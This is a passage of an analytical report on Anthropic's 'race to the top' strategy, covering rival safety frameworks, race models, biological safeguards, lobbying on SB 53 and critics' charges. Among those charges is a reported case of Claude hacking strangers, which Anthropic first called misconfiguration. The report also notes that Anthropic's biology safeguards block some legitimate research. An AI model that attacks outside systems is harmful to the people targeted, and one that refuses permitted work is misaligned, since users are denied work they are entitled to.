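Anthropic also thought that somebody must build an organization able to put new safety research into real systems quickly, which access alone doesn't achieve. A university laboratory can discover a better way to train a model, but it can't make a company use that method. The value of such an organization depends on whether rivals adopt its methods too, because otherwise those methods protect only its own models.

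### Practices that rivals copy

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top," one company's behavior spreads to others. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once the company publishes them. Good practices attract talented staff, so rivals who want the same people have a reason to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's most specific example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

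This partly answers an early criticism from Matuschak, whose notes on the 2023 essay, titled *Anthropic*, say the essay didn't explain why other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. They would if ignoring it meant losing engineers. Some precautions might also help a developer hire researchers even if they don't help it sell products. Unlike most customers, an experienced researcher choosing between two employers can ask what each does before it deploys a new model on its own computers.

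The account flatters Anthropic and comes from its chief executive, who doesn't name a practice or a rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing both to build superintelligence and to raise safety standards, and that it draws its rivals into both races. That might be a good trade if the safety standards rose high enough, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own are still woefully inadequate.

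*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but lists six points in its favor. One is that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would have been without it. In the illustrative calculation, each point Anthropic cuts from its rivals' risk lowers the overall risk by three quarters of a point.

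### A voice in policy

Anthropic also argues that success in the market gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. CA23 agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for this. A company at the frontier can tell lawmakers what its models do and which rules would be workable, and it can try a rule itself before asking for a law. For example, Amodei's November essay proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pacing of capabilities in general, and it describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken in the same direction.

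If such a law passed, it could do more than any example a cautious developer sets, because it would bind the developers least inclined to follow one. It would also remove the main disadvantage of caution, which is losing ground to less careful rivals.

But the value of a developer's influence depends on what it asks for, which can change quickly. In January, Amodei (2026) recommended in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people advocate limited rules while they waited for evidence that might justify stronger ones. By November he wanted speed limits. The two positions are consistent, since he had said in January that stronger measures might become necessary. Still, for most of the months in between, the company's influence favored weaker rules than its chief executive now thinks are needed.

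Commercial interest could also distort the advice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its CEO called for slowing it down. A company in the lead can gain from rules that keep everyone in their current positions. The rules could still be good, but this is a reason for lawmakers to hear from people who don't sell AI.

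So8res goes further and argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because they can do it more safely than their competitors has an even greater responsibility to change, through political effort, the circumstances that force that choice.

### A lead to spend on safety

A developer that is ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without immediately being overtaken. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes how this might work. He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants developers to have a Plan C in case governments don't agree to one. Under Plan C, the companies that take safety seriously stop together when AI is on the brink of superintelligence. They pause for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allows and "burn the lead" on research into making the AI safe. Then they release it just before a less careful rival would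 have overtaken them.

The developers would wait until the brink so that they could use very advanced AI to help with the research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right.

According to CA23, Anthropic is following a plan of this kind by itself, but will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have to finish its most important safety work in a few weeks while knowing that a competitor was about to catch up. A joint pause might last longer. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI five months ahead of the next developer, the two could stop together for about five months, but only if each trusted the other to do so.

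Even five months could be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't expect a solution within a year or two, even if AI speeds up safety research, and he thinks the American lead over China is much too short.

People at Anthropic tend to be more hopeful. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts its author's conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. They agreed that their disagreement depended largely on whether there was a 15% chance that aligning superhuman AI would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The author suspects that Anthropic employees have biased reasons for thinking the danger is so low, but concedes that someone who sincerely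 believed the 5% figure would face a harder choice, because they would have to weigh that danger against the risk of catastrophic misuse.

How a developer uses its lead also matters. Lifland estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones, would have more effect. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period. In Lifland's model, keeping this up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are medians from wide distributions.

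### How much caution a leader can afford

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues implies a further limit. In their formula for the leader's safety, *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), every team has the same enmity, *e*. The extension below, worked out for this report, lets enmity differ between teams.

By the same reasoning as before, the runner-up will undercut the leader unless *s* is at most Δ/*e*₂, where *e*₂ is the runner-up's enmity toward the leader. The leader's enmity doesn't affect this limit, so however little a cautious leader minds losing, its safety depends on how much the runner-up minds. If there are several rivals, the leader has to satisfy the condition for each of them, so the lowest limit applies.

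In the earlier example, A is at 0.8, B is at 0.6, and both have an enmity of 1 toward everyone, so A chooses a safety level of 0.2. The table shows what happens if a cautious developer, C, joins them.

| C's choice | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | A | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters in first place, at 0.9 | C | 0.1 | 90% |
| Enters at 0.9, and rivals' enmity toward C is only 0.25 | C | 0.4 | 60% |
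| Enters in second place, at 0.7, with no enmity toward A | A | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters at 0.7 with an enmity of 1 toward A | A | 0.1 | 90% |

If C takes first place with a lead of 0.1 over a hostile rival, it has to be less safe than A would have been without C. To be safer than A would have been, C needs a lead of more than 0.2, or rivals that mind its success less than half as much as a disaster. In second place, C does no harm as long as its own enmity is 0.5 or less.

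If C doesn't care who wins, it prefers to stay out of first place in this example, because a safety level of 0.2 is better than 0.1. If its enmity toward A is above 0.5, it prefers to enter, even though this raises the risk. A cautious developer that is strongly convinced the wrong company must not win can therefore make the race more dangerous.

This result counts against entry only if A would have been as careful as competition allowed. This is true by assumption in the model, where all teams want complete safety and differ only in capability and enmity. If A would have chosen a safety level of 0.05 even without competitive pressure, because its leaders dismiss the danger, C's level of 0.1 would be an improvement. The case for a cautious developer to enter is therefore stronger if its rivals are careless because they dismiss the danger than if they are careless because of the race.

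### Building the decisive system

The calculations so far assume that only the first powerful AI matters. If several developers build one within a few weeks of each other, any of those AIs could cause a catastrophe, so a cautious newcomer can raise the overall risk even if it is safer than the others. Suppose the existing developers pose a combined risk of 30%, and the newcomer adds an independent risk of 15%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, which puts the overall risk at 40.5%. To offset this, the newcomer would have to reduce the others' risk by more than 12 points, to about 17.6%.

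The newcomer's AI could reduce the risk from other AI in two ways. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. CA23 believes that Anthropic actually has a more drastic strategy, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to work on alignment, and then gamble on a "pivotal act". This term usually means a single action that permanently changes the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

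CA23 infers this strategy from Anthropic's behavior. Amodei rejects a similar description, writing that his strategy is not to finish a safe AI before anyone else can finish an unsafe one. But he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which still gives his company a reason to hurry.

Three of CA23's points in the strategy's favor concern this last stage. The first is that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full. The second is that the plan might be the best one available if the risk of AI pursuing its own goals is negligible. The third is that people today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to accumulate power. The second point is in tension with the case for a cautious developer, because caution about misaligned AI helps little if misalignment is unlikely.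 The third supports Anthropic only if its own people, or the values they train into Claude, would use power better than others would.

CA23 says that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. This is some evidence that Anthropic makes better choices, but good behavior in everyday tasks may not predict what a far more powerful system would do.

Rivals can make the same argument about themselves. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, compares Plan C with openly nationalistic calls for America to win. He concludes that the two are nearly the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. If several developers believe this, at most one can be right about being the safest, but all of them will speed up.

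### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

In his January essay, Amodei called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Both could be partly right. It is hard to imagine nobody ever building powerful AI, but a ten-year delay would matter a great deal, and Amodei himself assumes that people can change the timing when he calls for slowing down.

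The case for taking part requires that the developer's withdrawal would make little difference, not that powerful AI is inevitable. Suppose a global pause would reduce the 30% risk in the first example to 5%. If the newcomer made such a pause 15 percentage points more likely by staying out, the overall risk would fall by 3.75 points, as much as it would from joining. If joining would also have made its rivals safer by 5 points, staying out would have to make the pause 30 points more likely to match it. Both thresholds would be lower if joining sped up the race. For example, if the faster race added 2 points of risk, a 7-point increase in the chance of a pause would be enough in the case without influence on rivals.

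One company's withdrawal might not have so large an effect, and people disagree even about whether it would help. Scott Alexander opposes SURA, a strategy in which companies "stop unilaterally" and their staff quit to raise awareness. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Alexander believes the strategy would make a global pause less likely and weaken Plan C. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of it to help with both, although he admits that the effect on Plan C is unclear.

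A developer could also test the premise that others will race regardless of what it does. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but if others did follow, it would learn that the premise was wrong.

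The belief that a race is unavoidable can also cause one. In the assurance game described earlier, two developers will both race if each is sure the other will. Amodei makes a similar point about the conviction that AI will end in disaster, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

### Staying somewhat behind

A cautious developer could also take part without trying to lead. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because the race to the top works better for the leading company but being ahead accelerates the field. He says in a footnote that the race to the top still works "to some extent" from behind. Citing this concession, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to push the frontier if it can raise standards from second place.

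Anthropic once held back for a similar reason. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

As a rough comparison, suppose a follower has no chance of being first and makes its rivals safer by 3 points, while a leader could make them safer by 5. Before counting the risk added by speeding up the race, the follower reduces risk by 3 points, and the newcomer with a 25% chance of being first reduces it by 7.5. Competing for first place is then better only if it adds less than 4.5 points more risk through acceleration than following does. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a small change in any of them could reverse the result.

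A developer that deliberately stayed slightly behind the frontier would lose little in research, since models at that level are now good enough for much of it. It would lose more in hiring and policy, where prestige and money count. Anthropic says that commercial success pays for its frontier research and gives it influence. Business customers can quickly switch to a better model, so the follower would have to compete on price, reliability or ease of use, and it might shrink until rivals and lawmakers stopped listening to it. It would also give up any lead it could use for safety work at the end, though if CA23's estimate is right, that lead is worth less than a month.

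## Has a cautious developer's example changed what its rivals do?

If a cautious developer is unlikely to win the race, its case for taking part depends mainly on whether rivals follow its example. Good evidence of influence would show that rivals adopted a practice soon after the first company did, that they gave its example as a reason, and that no law or other shared cause explains the change better.

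The last condition is the hardest to meet. Frontier developers build similar models at about the same time, hire from the same small pool of researchers and answer to the same governments, so they would often make similar changes even if they ignored each other. An example can also simply bring a change forward. If a law would have forced a rival to adopt a practice in 2026, and a competitor's example persuades it to start in 2024, the example has added only two years of the practice.

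### Safety frameworks

The safety framework is the most likely case of a cautious developer influencing its rivals. It is a public document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven companies besides Anthropic had frameworks by March 2026, and that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

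The early frameworks have similar structures. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI defined four levels of risk, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels". Each developer planned stronger precautions for models that reached a higher level.

In a February review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counted its influence on rivals as a success, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Google, promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. That promise explains most of the later frameworks well. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the month of the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft.

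OpenAI's framework came too early to be a response to Seoul, but governments were already pressing developers in 2023. Before its own summit that November, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced in late October that it was writing one on catastrophic risk. A nonprofit called ARC Evals, now METR, had developed the concept of a responsible scaling policy before Anthropic adopted one, and Anthropic credited the nonprofit at the time. Google DeepMind wrote that its framework drew on the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", the British government's term.

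Anthropic's example therefore probably shaped the form of its rivals' frameworks and made some of them appear sooner, but it can't be credited with all eleven. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for the Seoul deadline, Anthropic's example and British pressure together brought its framework forward by about 14 months. Even the Seoul promise isn't a fully separate cause, because its drafters already had Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents to work from.

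Adopting a framework is also weak evidence of how strict it is. Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

### Biological safeguards

Anthropic claims a narrower success with safeguards against using AI to make biological weapons. In May 2025 it switched on safeguards that the RSP required, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic wrote in its review that some other companies had implemented similar classifiers.

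The dates make it hard to tell who influenced whom. Anthropic published research on classifiers early in 2025. In April, a month before Anthropic switched on its safeguards, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a monitor trained to catch dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. In July, OpenAI added further protections when it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology.

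Both companies also had an obvious shared reason to install classifiers, because they found the same danger in their models within a few months of each other. OpenAI had warned in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Better evidence for Anthropic's influence would be a rival that installed classifiers before its own tests gave it a reason to, or that said it was following Anthropic.

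In one respect, competition has worked against caution. Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own models (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). The safeguards block some legitimate research, so a biologist has a good reason to prefer a looser model. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem, and in its own tests an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of Amodei's argument. A race to the top works only if strictness attracts more people than it drives away, and among these customers it seems to drive away more.

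### Reports, rules for models and outside evaluators

Several practices that people now associate with Anthropic began elsewhere. Google researchers proposed the model card, a short public description of a model's uses and limits, in 2018. In March 2023, OpenAI published a much longer "system card" about the dangers of GPT-4, which included tests by ARC Evals. Anthropic's system cards are now very detailed, but OpenAI helped establish the practice.

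Published rules for how models should behave have a similarly mixed history, and it is hard to identify a leader. Google DeepMind listed the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, in 2022. OpenAI released part of its guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023, and Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude that May. OpenAI followed with its more detailed Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic replaced its list in January 2026 with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind it. No law required the companies to publish any of this, and they may well have learned from one another.

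The rewritten RSP allows for competitors' examples to influence Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's precautions if it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at a similar cost. They encourage other companies to promise the same.

Anthropic's clearest recent innovation is the Risk Report, which it promised in February 2026 to publish every three to six months. Each report estimates the overall danger from the company's models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. If rivals publish such reports later, the reason may be legal pressure rather than Anthropic's example. Williams and Freund note that the contents overlap with what California law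 and the European Union's code of practice already expect companies to tell regulators.

Outside review of these reports started out weaker than the reports themselves. The RSP requires it only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. The capability condition is a very high bar. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require outside review but that it was running pilots.

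The idea of embedded evaluators spread faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026) and had begun working with them by November. In the meantime, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei mentions the accord immediately after Anthropic's commitment, but he doesn't claim that one caused the other. The accord's recommendation also doesn't show that rivals have adopted these steps, and a developer that admits evaluators now may be responding to the White House rather than to Anthropic.

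According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an outside group found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Rivals worried about similar headlines might even take this as a reason to keep outside assessors out.

### From example to law

A voluntary practice can also become law, which binds even developers that would not have copied it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Williams and Freund write that companies' frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

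Amodei described Anthropic's part in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) prints in full in Chinese. He begins with SB 1047, a stronger California bill from 2024. In his view, the governor would almost certainly veto it unless a large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all the large companies hated it. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, didn't count as large.

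Amodei says he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He wrote several alternative structures for it, discussed them with the bill's sponsor and drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks Anthropic almost succeeded, but the companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict. Anthropic sent a cautiously supportive letter and Amodei phoned Governor Newsom, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

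According to Amodei, Anthropic had also written a stronger draft that was one of the inputs to SB 53. The bill's author later had to compromise to keep at least one large developer other than Anthropic neutral. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes it played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

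This is a participant's account of private negotiations, so outsiders can't easily check it. Support from a frontier developer plausibly helped, because lawmakers could see that a company already did what the bill required. But SB 53 had other causes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and the bill's author drew on it.

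If Amodei's account is accurate, it is also evidence against the race to the top. Two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, no other large developer would even stay neutral on the stronger version of a bill about such frameworks. Anthropic's example had persuaded rivals to publish frameworks but not to accept strict legal duties.

Safety advocates have criticized Anthropic for asking for too little. Some doubted that SB 1047 was doomed and wondered why open support from a leading developer would not have improved its chances. Amodei says in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that most policymakers found it hard to take radical effects seriously before they appeared, so Anthropic sought modest rules that would keep options open and allow a fast reaction later. He now says that safety advocates made things worse by promoting a bill that was too strong and turning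 it into a partisan issue, and that this helped build a lasting coalition against regulation.

Other critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation, and for selfish reasons. The chip maker Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" was "not a 'race to the top'". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that after Amodei's December post, a critic named Alexey Fateev asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law.

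Amodei says he studied the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that it happens in some industries but that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI. SB 53 gives those critics little support, because it is poorly suited to keeping out start-ups. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic.

### Calvin's charges and Amodei's list

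The argument intensified in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices leaked. The draft would have overridden parts of state law and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

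Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft took its risk threshold directly from California law and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it later. Amodei answered this kind of objection in December by arguing that an agency with unlimited discretion often becomes lax because nobody makes it justify its decisions. He said an agency that has to persuade a court is more rigorous. He admitted that this position can look like corporate self-interest.

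On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied at length two days later. The table is based on the summary of both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

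| Calvin's charge against Anthropic | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| It set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, from before his call for pacing |
| It made deals for $500 billion of compute | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends huge amounts of compute on speeding up AI research | The same |
| It rewrote the RSP and abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
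| It was first to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| It told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were due to "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals, and later backtracked | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord | Anthropic could have handled this better |
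| It circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled this better |

The sixth charge is more serious than it may look. Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so regulators may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the RSP.

Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes he conceded, although Mowshowitz understands him to mean that the right number of mistakes is not zero. In December, Amodei said more specifically that Anthropic should not have made the bill's text look like a complete proposal, and that the text overrode too much state law. He said he had not read it himself, because he didn't regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law.

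Amodei's main reply was a list of his own, of nine things that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- It helped to pass SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular.
- It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
- It held back its Mythos models from general release for about four months.
- It called for the government to have the power to block releases, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
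- It refused the Pentagon's terms.
- It supported controls on exporting advanced chips.
- It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control.
- It published extensive risk reports and system cards.
- It planned to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, if shareholders agreed.

He argued that these far outweigh Calvin's list, and that many of the things Calvin criticized follow from running a race to the top from the frontier.

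Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were costly and doubts that any was a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate. 新智元 notes that Amodei did not say how much revenue Anthropic lost, or how much risk it avoided, by delaying Mythos. It also reports Calvin's most pointed argument, that if OpenAI had done the nine things on his list, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed and recklessness.

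Calvin's comparison is a useful test for both lists. Anyone who would dismiss a list of costly good deeds from OpenAI as public relations should be equally wary of Amodei's. His list is still better evidence than a mission statement, because a company that cared only about profit would probably not have made all those choices. But the two lists can't simply cancel out, because giving away shares does nothing to reduce the danger from a model that Anthropic develops too quickly.

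Amodei's list is even weaker evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. Other developers have to comply with SB 53 whatever they think of Anthropic. Some rivals advertise their looser biology safeguards, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI is withdrawing its support for export controls. Anthropic's example seems to have had the least effect in these two areas, where a rival would lose the most by following it.

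### Did the whole industry improve?

Independent ratings cover more than any single practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, has outside experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first in all three editions from December 2024 to December 2025, but its grade rose only from C to C+. OpenAI rose from D+ to C in July 2025 and to C+ in December. Google DeepMind rose from D+ to C− and then to C in the same two editions.

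These grades suggest that Anthropic's closest rivals caught up with it, as the race to the top predicts. The effect was weaker among companies with lower grades. Meta rose from F to D and xAI from D− to D by July 2025, but both were still in the D range in December, along with the Chinese developers in the index. Pressure from job candidates could explain this pattern if it acts mainly on companies that compete with Anthropic for researchers. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had large safety teams before Anthropic published its first framework.

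In July 2025, another nonprofit, SaferAI, scored how well developers manage risk. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. A developer that writes its first safety framework can raise its grade without changing how it trains a model, and an assessor can't see precautions that a company keeps secret. The editions of the index also differ in their questions and the companies they cover, so a small change in a grade may not reflect any change in a company's practices.

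More importantly, the ratings measure precautions rather than danger. In July 2025, no company in the index scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could be right even though Anthropic has the best grade, because a developer can take more precautions than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if its models are improving faster than its precautions.

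## Has the cautious developer made the race faster?

A developer that joins the race to set a safer example does little good if its entry makes everyone hurry. In the break-even calculation, joining stopped being worthwhile once the acceleration added as much risk as the newcomer's care removed. The case against Anthropic therefore depends heavily on how much it has sped up its rivals.

A cautious developer can speed up a race in several ways. It adds another competitor for the lead, and if its models are better than its rivals', they have to improve theirs. Rivals can also copy its techniques. It attracts money and talent that might otherwise have gone outside AI, and it gives people who fear the technology a respectable reason to help build it. A developer that stays behind the frontier doesn't pressure rivals by releasing better models, but it can still speed up the race in the other ways.

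### Founding a safer rival

OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that would not need to earn a return for investors.

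OpenAI's 2018 charter warned against a late-stage race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing and start helping if a careful project with similar values came close to success first. But it said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic later used nearly the same argument to defend its own position.

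Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders. When they announced the company in May 2021, Amodei said its goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them for people's benefit. He later said that arguing against someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

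Musk announced xAI in July 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he would pause AI if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build AI in a good way. In June 2024, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

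Distrust of existing developers thus helped to create four companies in nine years. Each founder may have had good reasons for that distrust, but OpenAI did not displace Google, and Anthropic did not displace OpenAI, so the newcomers increased the number of competitors. But people also start AI companies without this motive. Researchers from Google and Meta founded the French developer Mistral in 2023 mainly to build efficient, open models, so there would have been new competitors anyway.

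### The founders' work at OpenAI

Some critics think Anthropic's founders accelerated AI most before they started the company. Amodei helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and three other future founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, co-wrote a paper on scaling laws with other researchers. It showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, which gave developers a reason to spend far more on them. Amodei and Brown had also co-written a 2017 paper on training AI from people's judgments of which behavior is better. OpenAI later used this method to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

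Without this work, OpenAI could not have built ChatGPT when it did. Critics guess that such a product arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. They point out that Google's leaders would not invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3, and treated them as urgent only after ChatGPT.

Some evidence also suggests that others were close. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters several months before the much larger GPT-3, and Google had demonstrated a chatbot by 2021. The figure of "a few years" could be right, but nobody can test it.

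One defense of early scaling is that it makes progress more gradual. If developers had waited, chips would have kept improving, and the first company to build a large model might have made a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. But ChatGPT set off huge investment in chips, so scaling early may have increased the supply of hardware that it was supposed to use up gradually.

This history counts against the founders' judgment more than against their decision to start Anthropic, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after they had left. But Anthropic may have affected when OpenAI released it. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which Anthropic had chosen not to release. If so, Anthropic sped up the race simply by being a competitor.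 In August of that year, Amodei had told an interviewer that Anthropic didn't cause the acceleration after ChatGPT and that Google's reaction mattered far more.

### Claude 3 and the alleged promise

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people in AI safety were angry because they thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

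They had some grounds for this. In its 2023 essay on its core views, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Holding back its first chatbot was consistent with that wish. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy not to advance the frontier. When a critic later raised this with several employees, some said the company had never committed to this and had only generally been trying to do it at the time.

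The public evidence for a promise is weaker. The sentence in the essay expresses a wish and mainly explains a publication policy. Amodei had spoken of "more capable" systems from the start. In April 2023, TechCrunch published parts of an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By April 2023, then, at least some investors were hearing that Anthropic meant to lead.

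Anthropic probably never made a binding public promise not to push the frontier, but it let people who cared about the question believe it had made something close to one. Investors and staff who feared a race may have helped the company because they believed this. When it released Claude 3, Anthropic wrote openly about pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities" and argued that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI.

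Claude 3 could have sped up the race by making OpenAI release its next model sooner, cut back on testing, or move staff from safety to capabilities. Defenders of the release thought all of these unlikely because GPT-4 was already a year old, Claude 3 was only slightly better, and Google had announced a comparable model the previous December. One defender estimated that, at worst, the release would bring powerful AI forward by about three months. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months after Claude 3, but no public evidence shows that Claude 3 made it hurry, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025.

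### Techniques that rivals copied

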